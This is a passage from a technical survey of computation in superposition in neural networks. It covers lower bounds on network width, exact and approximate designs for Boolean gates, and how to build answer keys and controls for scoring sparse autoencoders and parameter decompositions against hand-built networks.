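Suppose a single network design must be able to compute m′ ANDs and output them in any order the user chooses. Each of the m′! orders needs different weights, because a network with the same weights for two orders would compute the same function for both and be wrong for one. Specifying the weights therefore takes at least log₂(m′!) bits, or about m′ log m′.

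At a fixed depth, a network of width d has of order d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, and the width at least of order

√(m′ log m′).

For m′ = 10,000 gates, log₂(m′!) is about 118,000 bits. To hold that many bits, a single square matrix would need a width of 344 at one bit per weight, or 86 at 16 bits per weight.

The construction is wider than the lower bound by a factor of order √log m′, so the growth rate can be improved only slightly. It also doesn't depend on storing information in very precise weights. Adler and Shavit show that, because the weights are small multiples of a common unit, a suitable encoding needs only a few bits per weight on average.

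Counting is harder when the network may make mistakes. Adler and Shavit allow errors on a fixed fraction δ < 1/2 of the test inputs. They use one test input for each gate, with only that gate's two features active. Random inputs would be a weaker test, because a network that always outputs 0 could be nearly always right on them. Adler and Shavit choose orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2δ of the test inputs, so a network within the error limit can match only one of them. At least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! such orders exist. With 10,000 gates and a 10% error rate, the weights must still hold about 92,000 bits.

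In *A lay introduction to On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, a collaborator of Hänni writes that they had expected this step, making the counting rigorous in the presence of noise, to be easy. It turned out to be hard, and the collaborator was impressed that Adler and Shavit put in the work and succeeded.

The bound applies even to a layer that only rearranges its features. A width of order log m is enough to store m features, but a network that can be set to perform any permutation of them needs a width of order √(m log m), because its weights must specify where each feature goes.

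### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem applies to a family of functions as a whole, so it doesn't give the width that any particular member needs. Most members need long descriptions, but some may have short ones. For example, a list of gates with a regular pattern might fit into a much narrower network than a random list of the same length. The conversion from bits to neurons also depends on depth and precision, so a network with more layers or more precise weights could be narrower.

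The strongest version relies on the order of the outputs. If only the set of gates matters, the count is smaller. Choosing 10,000 gates from the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features takes about 71,000 bits. If the list includes every pair, only one set is possible, and specifying it takes no bits. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their bounds may overstate the width for tasks where order doesn't matter.

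They also consider whether the theorem applies to language models. It doesn't apply directly to a trained model, which computes a single function, but it might apply to the untrained architecture if training on differently shuffled versions of a text produced sufficiently different functions. They suggest this for future work and do not try to prove it.

### Why universal AND can be narrower

The width of Hänni and colleagues' universal AND layer grows only as a power of log m. This is compatible with a lower bound of √(m′ log m′) because the two results measure different quantities.

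The builder of a universal AND layer draws its weights without using a list of gates. The readouts contain all the information about which gate is which, and they don't count toward the width. In the running example, 499,500 readouts each select about 25 of the 10,000 neurons. Specifying the order of the gates takes 8.7 million bits, which fits easily in the readouts' roughly 12.5 million selections of about 13 bits each.

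In Adler and Shavit's network, a layer must pass the outputs of its chosen gates to the next layer through d neurons. The builder multiplies the readouts into a d × d matrix, which must hold all the information about the list of chosen gates. A matrix whose width is a power of log m is too small to hold it. The same difficulty appeared earlier as interference, when each neuron in a second universal AND layer had to add up about 25,000 readouts.

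Newgas draws the same distinction for a dense universal AND network with one coordinate per input and output. The network uses few neurons but many parameters, so it is far from the theoretical limits.

### Memory blocks with no error

The builder can avoid interference altogether if only one circuit is ever active. The scheme in *block structured computation in superposition* relies on this to pack N small networks, each with c neurons per layer, into a large one. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) attribute the scheme to Gibson (2025).

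The builder divides d neurons into d/c blocks of c neurons and labels each small network with an ordered pair of blocks (i, j). There are (d/c)² such pairs, so N = (d/c)². The computation then moves back and forth between the two blocks:

1. The input goes into block i, and some extra neurons carry the labels i and j.
2. The label j sends a very large negative bias to every block in the next layer except block j. All the other blocks therefore output 0.
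3. Block j receives the activations of block i through a c × c set of weights, which perform the first step of small network (i, j). The label i supplies the biases for that step.
4. The next layer does the same in the opposite direction, from block j to block i, and so on.

Many small networks share each neuron, but within one layer each weight between blocks belongs to only one network. Every other block is at 0, so the active computation receives no interference.

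A test version used 1,024 neurons, divided into 128 blocks of eight, for 16,384 small networks. The labels took another 256 neurons, bringing the total width to 1,280. Without sharing neurons, the small networks would need 131,072 per layer. A later improvement writes one of the two labels in binary, which would reduce the total width to 1,159. The test covered only networks with a single computing layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so the computing steps can be chained.

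The scheme also uses its parameters efficiently. It needs two extra layers to load the input and unload the output. If the small networks have ten layers of eight neurons each, a parameter count implies that no scheme could fit more than about 35% more of them, in the limit of a large network.

This construction works only when exactly one small network is active. If (i, j) and (k, l) are active together, blocks j and l must both be open, so block j receives input from block k as well as block i. The extra input passes through the weights of small network (k, j), which should be inactive, and corrupts the result. The scheme in *Circuits in Superposition 2* tolerates several active networks, but its errors grow with depth. With s = 1, both schemes can hold about d²/c² small networks, up to logarithmic factors.

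The post requires zero error because neural networks can greatly amplify small disturbances, which makes it hard to get concrete sizes from a theory that allows noise between layers. The writer would rather have a construction that works perfectly with some probability and otherwise fails completely.

A commenter on *Ping pong computation in superposition*, another version of the post, found a weakness in the task. The general setup lets each small network encode its input in its own way, so the encoding could include a description of that network's weights. The large network would then only need to be a general-purpose emulator, and its width would no longer depend on N, because the information would enter with the input. The reply concedes that this is a good argument against the setup, and suggests considering only very deep small networks as a partial remedy. As with universal AND, the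 width is not very informative unless one also counts what the inputs and readouts contain.

### The published widths side by side

The table omits constant factors except in the last row. The widths from Hänni and colleagues and *Circuits in Superposition 2* also omit logarithms that multiply a power of m, N or 1/ε, except in the first row.

| Task | Source | Inputs | Error allowed | Active at once | Width |
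|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of every pair of m features | Hänni and colleagues | One per coordinate | Below ε on every allowed input | At most s features, s fixed | log⁸m / ε² |
| The same, with selected connections | Hänni and colleagues | Superposed | Below ε on every allowed input | At most s features, s fixed | √m / ε² in the theorem, m^(2/3) in the abstract |
| The same, with random Gaussian weights | Hänni and colleagues | Superposed, nearly constant length | Below ε | s features, s fixed | 1/ε², if m is at most a fixed power of the width |
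| Deep circuit with m gates per layer | Hänni and colleagues | Superposed | Below ε on all but a negligible share of inputs | At most s features in each layer | m^(2/3) s² |
| m′ chosen ANDs | Adler and Shavit | Superposed | None after rounding | At most 2 features | √m′ log m′ |
| m′ chosen ANDs | Adler and Shavit | Superposed | None after rounding | At most s features | √m′ log m′ × s 2ˢ log m |
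| Lower bound for m′ ANDs in any order | Adler and Shavit | Either format | Wrong on a fixed fraction below 1/2 of the test inputs | 2 features in each test input | At least √(m′ log m′) at fixed depth and precision |
| N small networks, c neurons per layer | *Circuits in Superposition 2* | Spread over shared neurons | Small | At most s small networks | sc√N |
| N small networks, c neurons per layer | *block structured computation in superposition* | Labelled with the active network | None | Exactly 1 small network | (c + 1)√N + log₂√N |

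The formulas do not reliably predict which design is narrowest at a given size. For a million gates, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m′ is 1,000, but the factors the table omits can outweigh that difference. A higher s also favors the approximate design, because its width grows as s² rather than 2ˢ.

### Choosing between approximate and exact designs

An exact construction gains the builder little in a network with one computing layer. The universal AND layer with about 2,800 neurons and a threshold of 0.9 already computes every gate correctly when s = 3, and nothing has to use its inaccurate readouts before thresholding. It also has far more gates than neurons at a size that is easy to work with, while Adler and Shavit's construction probably does not at 10,000 gates.

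The choice matters more when a second layer uses the results. In an approximate network, an unexpected activation deep in the circuit may come from a planted gate or from errors in earlier layers, and the builder has to measure those errors to tell which. An exact network removes this ambiguity, but it needs extra layers for rounding and a lot of resources when many features are active. The most practical exact network probably uses a list of gates in which each feature belongs to only a few, with s = 3 and no shutdown neuron. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million combinations of three active features, so a computer can still check them all. With four active features, there are about 41 billion.

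Memory blocks are the most efficient way to get many deep circuits with no error. They can test whether a decomposition method can follow a computation through shared neurons over many layers, but not whether it can separate circuits that are active at the same time, because the network never has more than one active at once.

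## Writing the answer key and scoring a decomposition against it

The builder of a network knows every weight and the reason for it. To score a decomposition, the builder must also decide which weights, activations or outputs count as one mechanism, and some designs allow many answers.

### What the weights leave open

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute Boolean functions and enumerated the possible explanations of each network. One network computed exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons. They first searched for circuits, subnetworks that give the right output by themselves, and for ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found many perfect circuits, and a single circuit could have several consistent readings.

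They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. For an algorithm to pass, changing one of its intermediate values had to affect the output in the same way as making the matching change to the neurons. Both algorithms passed with a perfect score, each at several places in the network.

Méloux and colleagues could see all the weights, so closer inspection would not have settled the matter. A hand-built network has a designer with one algorithm in mind, but this only helps if the design says which weights belong to which gate. The universal AND layer does not. Suppose one of its neurons connects to features A, B and C with weight 1, and the key should contain the gates A AND B and A AND C. A share α of A's weight could go to the first gate and the rest to the second:

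(1, 1, 1) = (α, 1, 0) + (1 − α, 0, 1).

No α gives two working gates, even though every α gives the right sum. With the neuron's bias of −1, each gate needs the full weight of 1 from A, so the weights would have to total 2.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) question more generally whether mechanisms sum to the weights. They suspect that mechanisms sometimes combine in a way closer to taking the larger value at each position. In their example, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and both need doubling, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. The neuron above is another case, since (1, 1, 1) is the entry-by-entry maximum of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A method whose components must sum to the weights can't return the gates of such a layer as separate working parts.

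A decomposition method can return one component per feature, containing that feature's weights to all the neurons. In the running example (1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05), each weight contributes to about 50 gates. If the components are instead gates, and each weight is split equally among its gates, an input with only A and B active needs about 1,400 components to bring the neurons for A AND B to full activation, compared with two when the split is by feature. A weight key for this layer should therefore list the 1,000 features rather than the 499,500 gates.

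The targeted design has a more natural key, because the builder writes each gate's weights separately and then adds them. The key is ambiguous only where two gates share both a feature and a neuron. In the earlier example with 100,000 pairs and 50 neurons per pair, two gates with a common feature also share a neuron about 22% of the time. These overlaps affect about 25,000 of the roughly ten million nonzero weights, and the builder can redraw the neuron sets involved. The key should also mark the quarter of each gate's neurons that are used in its readout, since a method that returns only those neurons has found the working part of the gate.

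### A small network with a clear key

The ambiguity disappears if every gate has two features of its own. For example, label 1,025 neurons (x, y), with x from 0 to 24 and y from 0 to 40. Label the gates (a, b), with both numbers from 0 to 40, and give each gate the 25 neurons for which

y = ax + b (mod 41).

Both of the gate's features connect to these neurons with weight 1, every bias is −1, and the gate's output is the average of its 25 neurons.

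This network computes 1,681 gates on 3,362 features, and every neuron serves 41 gates. The neuron sets are straight lines in arithmetic modulo a prime, so any two sets share at most one neuron. As with the evenly spread sets described earlier, this limits the error of a readout to (s − 1)/25 when s features are active. Rounding at 1/2 therefore gives the correct output for every input with up to 13 active features.

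The weights of one gate form the matrix uvᵀ, where u is 1 on the gate's 25 neurons and v is 1 on its two features. The 1,681 matrices sum exactly to the weight matrix, and no two have a nonzero entry in the same place. The biases need separate treatment because 41 gates share each one. Braun and colleagues treat the biases as one component that is active on every input, which suits this network.

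### Keys for function, directions and weights

Decomposition methods return different kinds of objects, so no single answer key can score them all. The table shows the three kinds of key, with the entries for one gate of the small network.

| Key | Entry for the gate A AND B | What it can mark |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Output is 1 when A and B are both on, and 0 otherwise | Any component's claimed truth table; the outputs of a replacement layer |
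| Directions and firing | Direction u, readout u/25, active when A and B are both on | The latents of a sparse autoencoder; the output side of a transcoder |
| Weights | The matrix uvᵀ | The components of a parameter decomposition; the input weights of a transcoder's latents, against v |

A high score on one answer key does not imply a high score on the others. For example, an autoencoder may find u without any information about v.

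The key must also include the inputs. If the builder activates features at random, three at a time, a gate of the small network is on in fewer than one input in 1,000, so the data will contain very few examples of active gates. If A and B only appear together, the data can't distinguish A AND B from A. A reasonable choice is to activate one complete pair and three single features from other pairs, so that each gate is sometimes on and often has just one of its two features active.

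### Readable gates that nobody planted

A function key has a further weakness, because a network can make a gate readable even if nobody built that gate into it. Hänni and colleagues prove this for layers with random weights. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and set every bias to 0. For a fixed s, a layer with width of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, then very likely makes the AND of every pair readable to within ε.

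The readout for k AND l is the sign-based one described earlier for superposed inputs. It adds the activations of neurons whose weights for k and l have the same sign and subtracts the rest. A scale factor of order √s/d makes the readout average 1 when both features are active. The remaining error comes from summing d random terms and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

With exactly three active features, the typical error is about 7.3/√d, or 0.07 for 10,000 neurons. The universal AND layer in the running example has the same width and a mean near-miss error of 0.10, so by this measure a random layer is about as good as the designed one.

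Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes, which are readouts fitted to labelled examples, can recover the exclusive or of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. They conclude that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses the concept. The same caution applies to a hand-built network. In the small network, any two features whose gates cross at a neuron make that neuron fire, so on most inputs its activity also indicates their AND. The network has over three million such accidental pairs and 1,681 planted gates. No output uses the accidental pairs as gates, and they affect the outputs only as interference.

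The key should therefore record which gates a later weight or output uses. A component that corresponds to an accidental AND is a real property of the activations but not a planted mechanism, so it should be scored separately. The controls should also include random networks. If a method seems to find the planted gates equally well in a random network of the same shape, its score reflects what can be read from such a network and is not evidence of what the builder planted.

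### Interference in the weights

Superposition also creates unintended connections between features. The effective weight between two features sums over every path from the first to the second through the network's narrower dimensions. Olah and colleagues study these weights in the toy model of storage from 2022, where they are the entries of WᵀW. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −1/2 to each of the other two. The −1/2 weights are interference weights, because they would be 0 in a network with enough dimensions.

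The note defines interference weights in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between the actual weight and the ideal weight the network would have without superposition. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The two definitions can disagree, and both take a lot of compute to apply to a large trained model.

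When Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a sparse set of connections between 128 features through 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not fully separate them. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well measures that need less computation, such as size or how often a weight has an effect, picked out the real ones. They describe this work as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

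In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same overlap in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raised the probability of "utions", which never followed it in the training data. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Ranking weights by how much they changed the output probabilities worked better for pruning than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But the middle of this ranking still mixed helpful and harmful weights.

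In a hand-built network the ideal weights are known, so the first definition can be applied by subtraction. In the earlier example, 1,000 features are encoded in 500 dimensions, and each neuron in the AND layer reads 50 features. Each neuron should have 50 weights of 1 and 950 of 0, but overlaps between feature directions add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to all 1,000. A method that keeps the effective weights above 1/2 will keep about 47 of the 50 intended weights and about 54 that are pure interference.

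Hand-built networks are a useful test case for decomposition methods. Shi and colleagues point out that one motive for decomposing weights is to separate intended connections from interference, but that nobody has tested whether decomposition does this on a network whose interference is known.

### Matching components to the key

Scoring starts by pairing the components with entries in the answer key. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) computes the cosine between every learned direction and every true one, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Its score is the average absolute cosine over the matched pairs. For a gate, the sign also matters, so a builder should use the signed cosine.

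One-to-one pairing prevents a component from being counted twice. If a latent in the small network responds equally to two gates and points along the sum of their directions, its cosine with each is about 0.71. If every gate is matched to its nearest latent, both gates score 0.71 even though the method hasn't separated them. With one-to-one pairing, only one of the two gates can be matched to that latent.

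Interpreting a cosine also requires a chance level for comparison. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35. This chance level falls as the dimension rises, so the same average cosine can be poor in one network and fairly good in another.

The sizes must agree too, because cosine similarity ignores size. A parameter decomposition could return two half-strength copies of uvᵀ, each with a cosine similarity of 1 with the planted component. Comparing the sizes of the matched and planted components reveals the split. For an autoencoder, the corresponding check is whether the latent's activation times its direction has the planted size.

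The next comparison is between when the component fires and when the planted gate is on. Precision is the share of the component's firings on which the gate is on, and recall is the share of the gate's active inputs on which the component fires. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high. Accuracy is useless here because, if each input turns on one of the 1,681 gates, a component that never fires is right about any particular gate 99.94% of the time.

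Near misses greatly affect precision. Suppose a latent fires whenever A is on, and the builder scores it as a detector of A AND B. On inputs with one complete pair and three single features, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57. On inputs that contain only complete pairs, all three scores would be 1.

After matching, some entries in the key may have no acceptable component, and some components may have no entry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count latents that never fire. They also measure uniqueness, the number of distinct true features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. A builder can sort the remaining surplus components further, into duplicates, mixtures of several gates, accidental ANDs and components that correspond to nothing in the network. A single average would hide the differences between these faults.

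### Removing a component

After matching a component to a planted gate by resemblance, we can remove it from the network to test whether the gate depends on it. If a parameter decomposition has found uvᵀ, subtracting this matrix from the weights should switch off A AND B and leave the other gates working. In the small network, the subtraction changes every other readout by at most 0.08, because each of the other gates shares at most one neuron with A AND B. The test inputs should include cases where other gates are on and near misses for those gates.

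Silencing the gate's 25 neurons is a much cruder intervention because it also removes one neuron from each of 1,000 other gates. When one of those gates is on, its readout is 4% lower. Rounding would hide this loss, but the losses add up when an experimenter silences several gates this way.

In the universal AND layer, the correct result of removing a component depends on the answer key. Removing a component for feature A should break all 999 gates that contain A. Requiring exactly one gate to fail would wrongly penalise a method that finds the layer's natural components.

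A removal test can fail as a score even when the intervention is sound. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked several standard scores on autoencoders trained on the SynthSAEBench data. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties always occur together. It measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the experimenter switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted property. An artificial autoencoder that had the true directions and returned their exact activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 50 or more latents switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse. The builder of a test network can make the same check by scoring the answer key alongside the decompositions, because any score that doesn't rank the key at or near the top needs repair.

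### Comparing the loss at the key and at the solution

If a method misses the planted gates, the builder can find out why by comparing the method's training loss for the solution it found with its loss for the answer key.

- If the key has the lower loss, the search failed. A better optimiser, more data or another starting point might help.
- If the solution has the lower loss, the objective prefers a wrong answer, and better optimisation would only make this worse.
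- If the two are about equal, the objective cannot tell them apart.

Olah's transcoder with the invented latent is an example of a bad objective, since one active latent was sparser than the three true neurons.

Braun and colleagues' loss has three terms. The first is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second penalises any change in the output when the network runs with only the components that the method estimates affect the output most. The third favours simple components by penalising the sum of the active components' singular values, each raised to a power below 1, as a smooth stand-in for rank.

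For the small network, the key makes the first term exactly 0. It also keeps the third term low, because each active gate has one singular value of about 7.1. Splitting a gate into separate components for A and B would give two singular values of 5, and so a larger third term at any power up to 1. The second term is not 0, because the original outputs contain interference from gates that are off, and this disappears when only the components of active gates remain. A method can reduce the second term by reproducing some of the interference, but its components may then deviate from the key. The builder can check for this by comparing the outputs again after rounding.

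The comparison is fair only if the method can represent the key. An autoencoder may have the right directions in its decoder but lack an encoder that detects when each one is active. In that case, the builder should fix the directions, train only the encoder and use the resulting loss in the comparison. It also helps to start the full training from the key. If training then moves to a different solution with a lower loss, the method's objective is causing the failure.

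### How high scores can mislead

Researchers have scored autoencoders against known directions on a large scale, but using activations from a random generator rather than from a network that computes something. These studies test the directions and firing patterns in an answer key, and they show that a method can score well on reconstruction, the usual measure, while finding almost none of the features.

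In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. Three of the four explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more. One of these three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, even though a direction counted as recovered if its cosine with any latent was above 0.8. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number for every input and recovered 99.9% of the directions.

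TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. Reading the features is harder at this density. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference gives each readout a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, so about 50 inactive features read above 1, the typical value of an active one. Under the threshold formula used earlier, recovering every feature would take about 840 dimensions. Constructed networks usually have far less interference than this, so the figure of 3 in 3,200 is a reason to be wary of reconstruction scores more than a prediction of how BatchTopK would do on those networks.

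When some features fired much more often than others, all four types explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. Anyone who builds a network with gates that fire at different rates should therefore report recovery separately for common and rare gates.

SynthSAEBench is larger and closer to what researchers expect of language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together, and some can be active only when a more general feature is. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also have more features than any autoencoder has latents. The best type of autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most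 of the shortfall comes from the autoencoders, not the activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the autoencoder with the best reconstruction was one of the worst at finding features. It uses matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to change how much the features overlapped. With more overlap, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the true directions and firing patterns less well. They conclude that it was fitting the accidental overlaps between features. A hand-built layer has many such overlaps, so a flexible encoder could fit them too.

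Even scores that use the true features can disagree. Chanin found that the match between directions stayed high when many latents were active, while F1 peaked at a lower number of active latents and then declined. Probes on up to 16 latents had accuracy above 0.99 for nearly every autoencoder, although the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Relying on any one of these scores could lead researchers to choose the wrong number of active latents or miss differences between methods.

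### Controls

Korznikov and colleagues devised controls for trained language models that carry over directly to hand-built ones. They trained some autoencoders with the directions or the encoder frozen, in addition to those mentioned earlier, whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the controls scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders 0.90 on how well a written description predicted a latent's firing. On editing facts, the controls scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72. Shi and colleagues add that the editing test was informative at only one of the three sites studied, and that in another study a task-specific editing test did distinguish frozen directions from trained ones.

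With an answer key, such controls give a scale for interpreting each score. The key's own score should be the top of that scale. A frozen random decoder and a copy of the trained autoencoder with shuffled directions show how high a method can score without having learned the right directions. The random network described above is the equivalent control for the network as a whole.

The experimenter also needs to know how much a score varies by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. One removal-based score had a standard deviation equal to 23% of its mean, compared with 0.2% for the steadiest probing score. When the standard deviation is estimated from five repeats, two single runs must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For a hand-built network, the repeats should vary the method's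 starting point and, if the network's design is random, its weights.

### Raising the difficulty until recovery fails

A score on one network doesn't show how close a method is to its limit. With the small network, the builder can change the amount of sharing in exact steps. If the gates use only L of the 41 possible values of a, there are 41L gates and every neuron serves exactly L of them. At L = 1, no neurons are shared and a list of the neurons already gives the answer, so any reasonable method should get full marks. At L = 25, there are as many gates as neurons, and at L = 41, there are 1,681 gates on 1,025 neurons.

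The other setting is s, the number of features active at once. The builder can fit the method for each combination of L from 1 to 41 and s from 2 to 13, then record where each mark begins to drop. The error bound holds throughout this range, so the network computes every gate correctly after rounding, and any failure to find a gate comes from the method. Beyond s = 13, the bound no longer guarantees this, and the builder has to check the planted readouts before attributing a missed gate to the method.

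Larger values of L also mean more gates, so the training data should grow too. Otherwise each gate appears less often, and the method may fail because it has too few examples rather than because gates share neurons. A second series can keep 1,681 gates but use fewer neurons per gate, by allowing fewer values of x. With 12 values, the network has 492 neurons, or about 3.4 gates per neuron. 41 gates still share each neuron, but a stray feature now disturbs a readout by up to 1/12, and rounding is guaranteed only up to s = 6. If a method works with 25 neurons per gate but not with 12 at the same s, the stronger interference is a more likely cause than the number of gates that share a neuron.

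## What decomposition methods have recovered from networks with known mechanisms

Researchers have tested parameter decompositions and transcoders on more than a dozen networks whose mechanisms they knew with some confidence. Most are small trained networks whose tasks are simple enough to suggest which mechanisms a method should recover. None of the networks computes Boolean gates in superposition. One does compute Boolean gates, but each of its neurons serves a single purpose.

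### Features stored in too few dimensions

The easiest test uses the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When only feature c is active, only column c of W affects the output. The correct decomposition therefore has one matrix per feature, with that feature's column in place and zeros elsewhere. These matrices sum to W. With five features in two dimensions, W has rank 2, so a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition returns at most two components and can't recover the five matrices.

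Braun and colleagues ran this test in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Their method uses gradients to estimate which components affect the output most. The experimenter has to choose in advance how many of them to keep per input on average, and the results are very sensitive to this number. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, got rid of it:

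1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces uvᵀ.
2. For each piece, train a tiny network to predict the piece's importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. It sees only the number v · a, where a is the input to the weight matrix.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, and train the result to match the original output.
4. Penalise high values of g.

The random numbers in step 3 test the requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination.

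The table gives the scores for W. The cosine compares each column of W with the same column of the best-matching component, and the size ratio divides the component's column length by the true length.

| Network | Attribution-based: cosine | Attribution-based: size ratio | Stochastic: cosine | Stochastic: size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
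| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

These scores compare one column at a time, so a decomposition that returned all of W as a single component would score a perfect 1 on both without separating any features. The evidence that the attribution-based method separated the five features comes from plots that show one column in each component. The stochastic method's pieces are rank-one, which rules out most failures of this kind. Every column of uvᵀ is a multiple of u, so one piece can match two features only if their directions lie on the same line.

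The attribution-based components pointed in the right direction but were 7% to 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that their penalty on singular values conflicts with the need to reproduce the output. The stochastic method penalises predicted importance rather than the size of the weights, and its components were nearly the right length.

### A matrix that every feature uses

The last two rows of the table come from x′ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), a variant with an identity matrix I in the middle that passes the stored features on unchanged. For the smaller network, Bushnaq and colleagues expected five pieces for W, one per feature, but only two for the identity, because nearly every input uses all of it. They found these seven pieces, and the surplus pieces shrank to almost nothing.

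A transcoder trained on a purely linear layer has no such stopping point. It can keep adding latents that are active on fewer and fewer inputs. In a parameter decomposition, the pieces must sum to the original weights, and a short calculation shows why this prevents endless splitting. Suppose there were five pieces φᵢvᵢᵀ, one for each feature direction φᵢ, and they summed to the two-dimensional identity. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. It is 2 for this identity and vᵢ · φᵢ for each piece, so

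Σᵢ vᵢ · φᵢ = 2.

But vᵢ · φᵢ is also the share of feature i that its own piece passes on, so the average share is only 2/5. The other pieces have to supply the rest, which means they can't be removed when their own features are off, and the five pieces fail the method's test.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The storage model computes nothing new, so Braun and colleagues also trained a network to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. The inputs and outputs share a 1,000-dimensional space, in which each input has a fixed random direction. A direct connection carries x, and a layer of 50 neurons has to supply the 100 ReLU functions. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network relied less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition would. Later work concluded that the network probably does not compute in superposition.

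Decomposition recovered a component for each of the 100 functions, spread over many of the shared neurons. As a check, researchers removed a random half of the components. The output barely changed when the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when they were removed. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing an apparently irrelevant one sometimes caused a large error.

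The number of components kept per input explains some of these faults. On average, one of the 100 inputs is active at a time. When Braun and colleagues kept 1.28 components per input, the method spread some functions over several components, but when they kept exactly 1, more components contained two complete functions. In the two-layer version of the network, restricting components to rank one in each layer prevented functions from merging and removed nearly all the splitting.

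The attribution-based and stochastic methods both split the layer's input weights into 100 parts, one per function, but they give different results for the output weights. Braun and colleagues reported about 100 components there too, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 pieces, many of them active together whichever input was on, and concluded that the whole matrix is one mechanism of rank 50.

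Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect. They chose theirs because it reproduces the network more cleanly, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. This is reasonable, but it means that the ground truth for the output weights, which is half of the total, came from comparing decompositions and so can't serve as an independent check on either method.

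The trace argument supports the later answer. One hundred rank-one components, each writing the output for its own function, could supply on average only 50/100 of what the output weights produce for those functions. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the penalty on importance, the stochastic method split the output weights into roughly 100 pieces, but the network's output became less accurate.

However, this argument assumes that a component must reproduce interference. Each function is supposed to affect only its own output. If we give each output its own component, containing only the weights that lead to that output, the component produces its output in full and omits the stray effects on the other 99. Both methods penalise that solution because they compare against the original network's outputs, which include the stray effects. Whether the output weights contain one mechanism or 100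 depends partly on whether interference counts as part of a mechanism. In a hand-built network, the builder can decide this before running any method.

Both groups also spread the neurons over several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, the attribution-based method recovered most of the functions but merged more pairs than before, while the stochastic method recovered all 100. The stochastic method also recovered 102 functions from a network with 17 neurons in each of three layers, which was too deep for the attribution-based method. Its results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed. The stochastic method returns only rank-one pieces within single layers, which must then be grouped into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them using their knowledge of the expected answer, but a user without that knowledge would need an algorithm.

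The successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for harmful combinations of ablations instead of only sampling them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to the 67-million-parameter language model mentioned earlier. They traced how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets, and edited its weights by hand to change what it computes. These edits are useful evidence, but the model's true mechanisms are unknown, so the pieces the method found can't be checked against them. The search can also miss the most harmful combination.

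### Circuits that share weights

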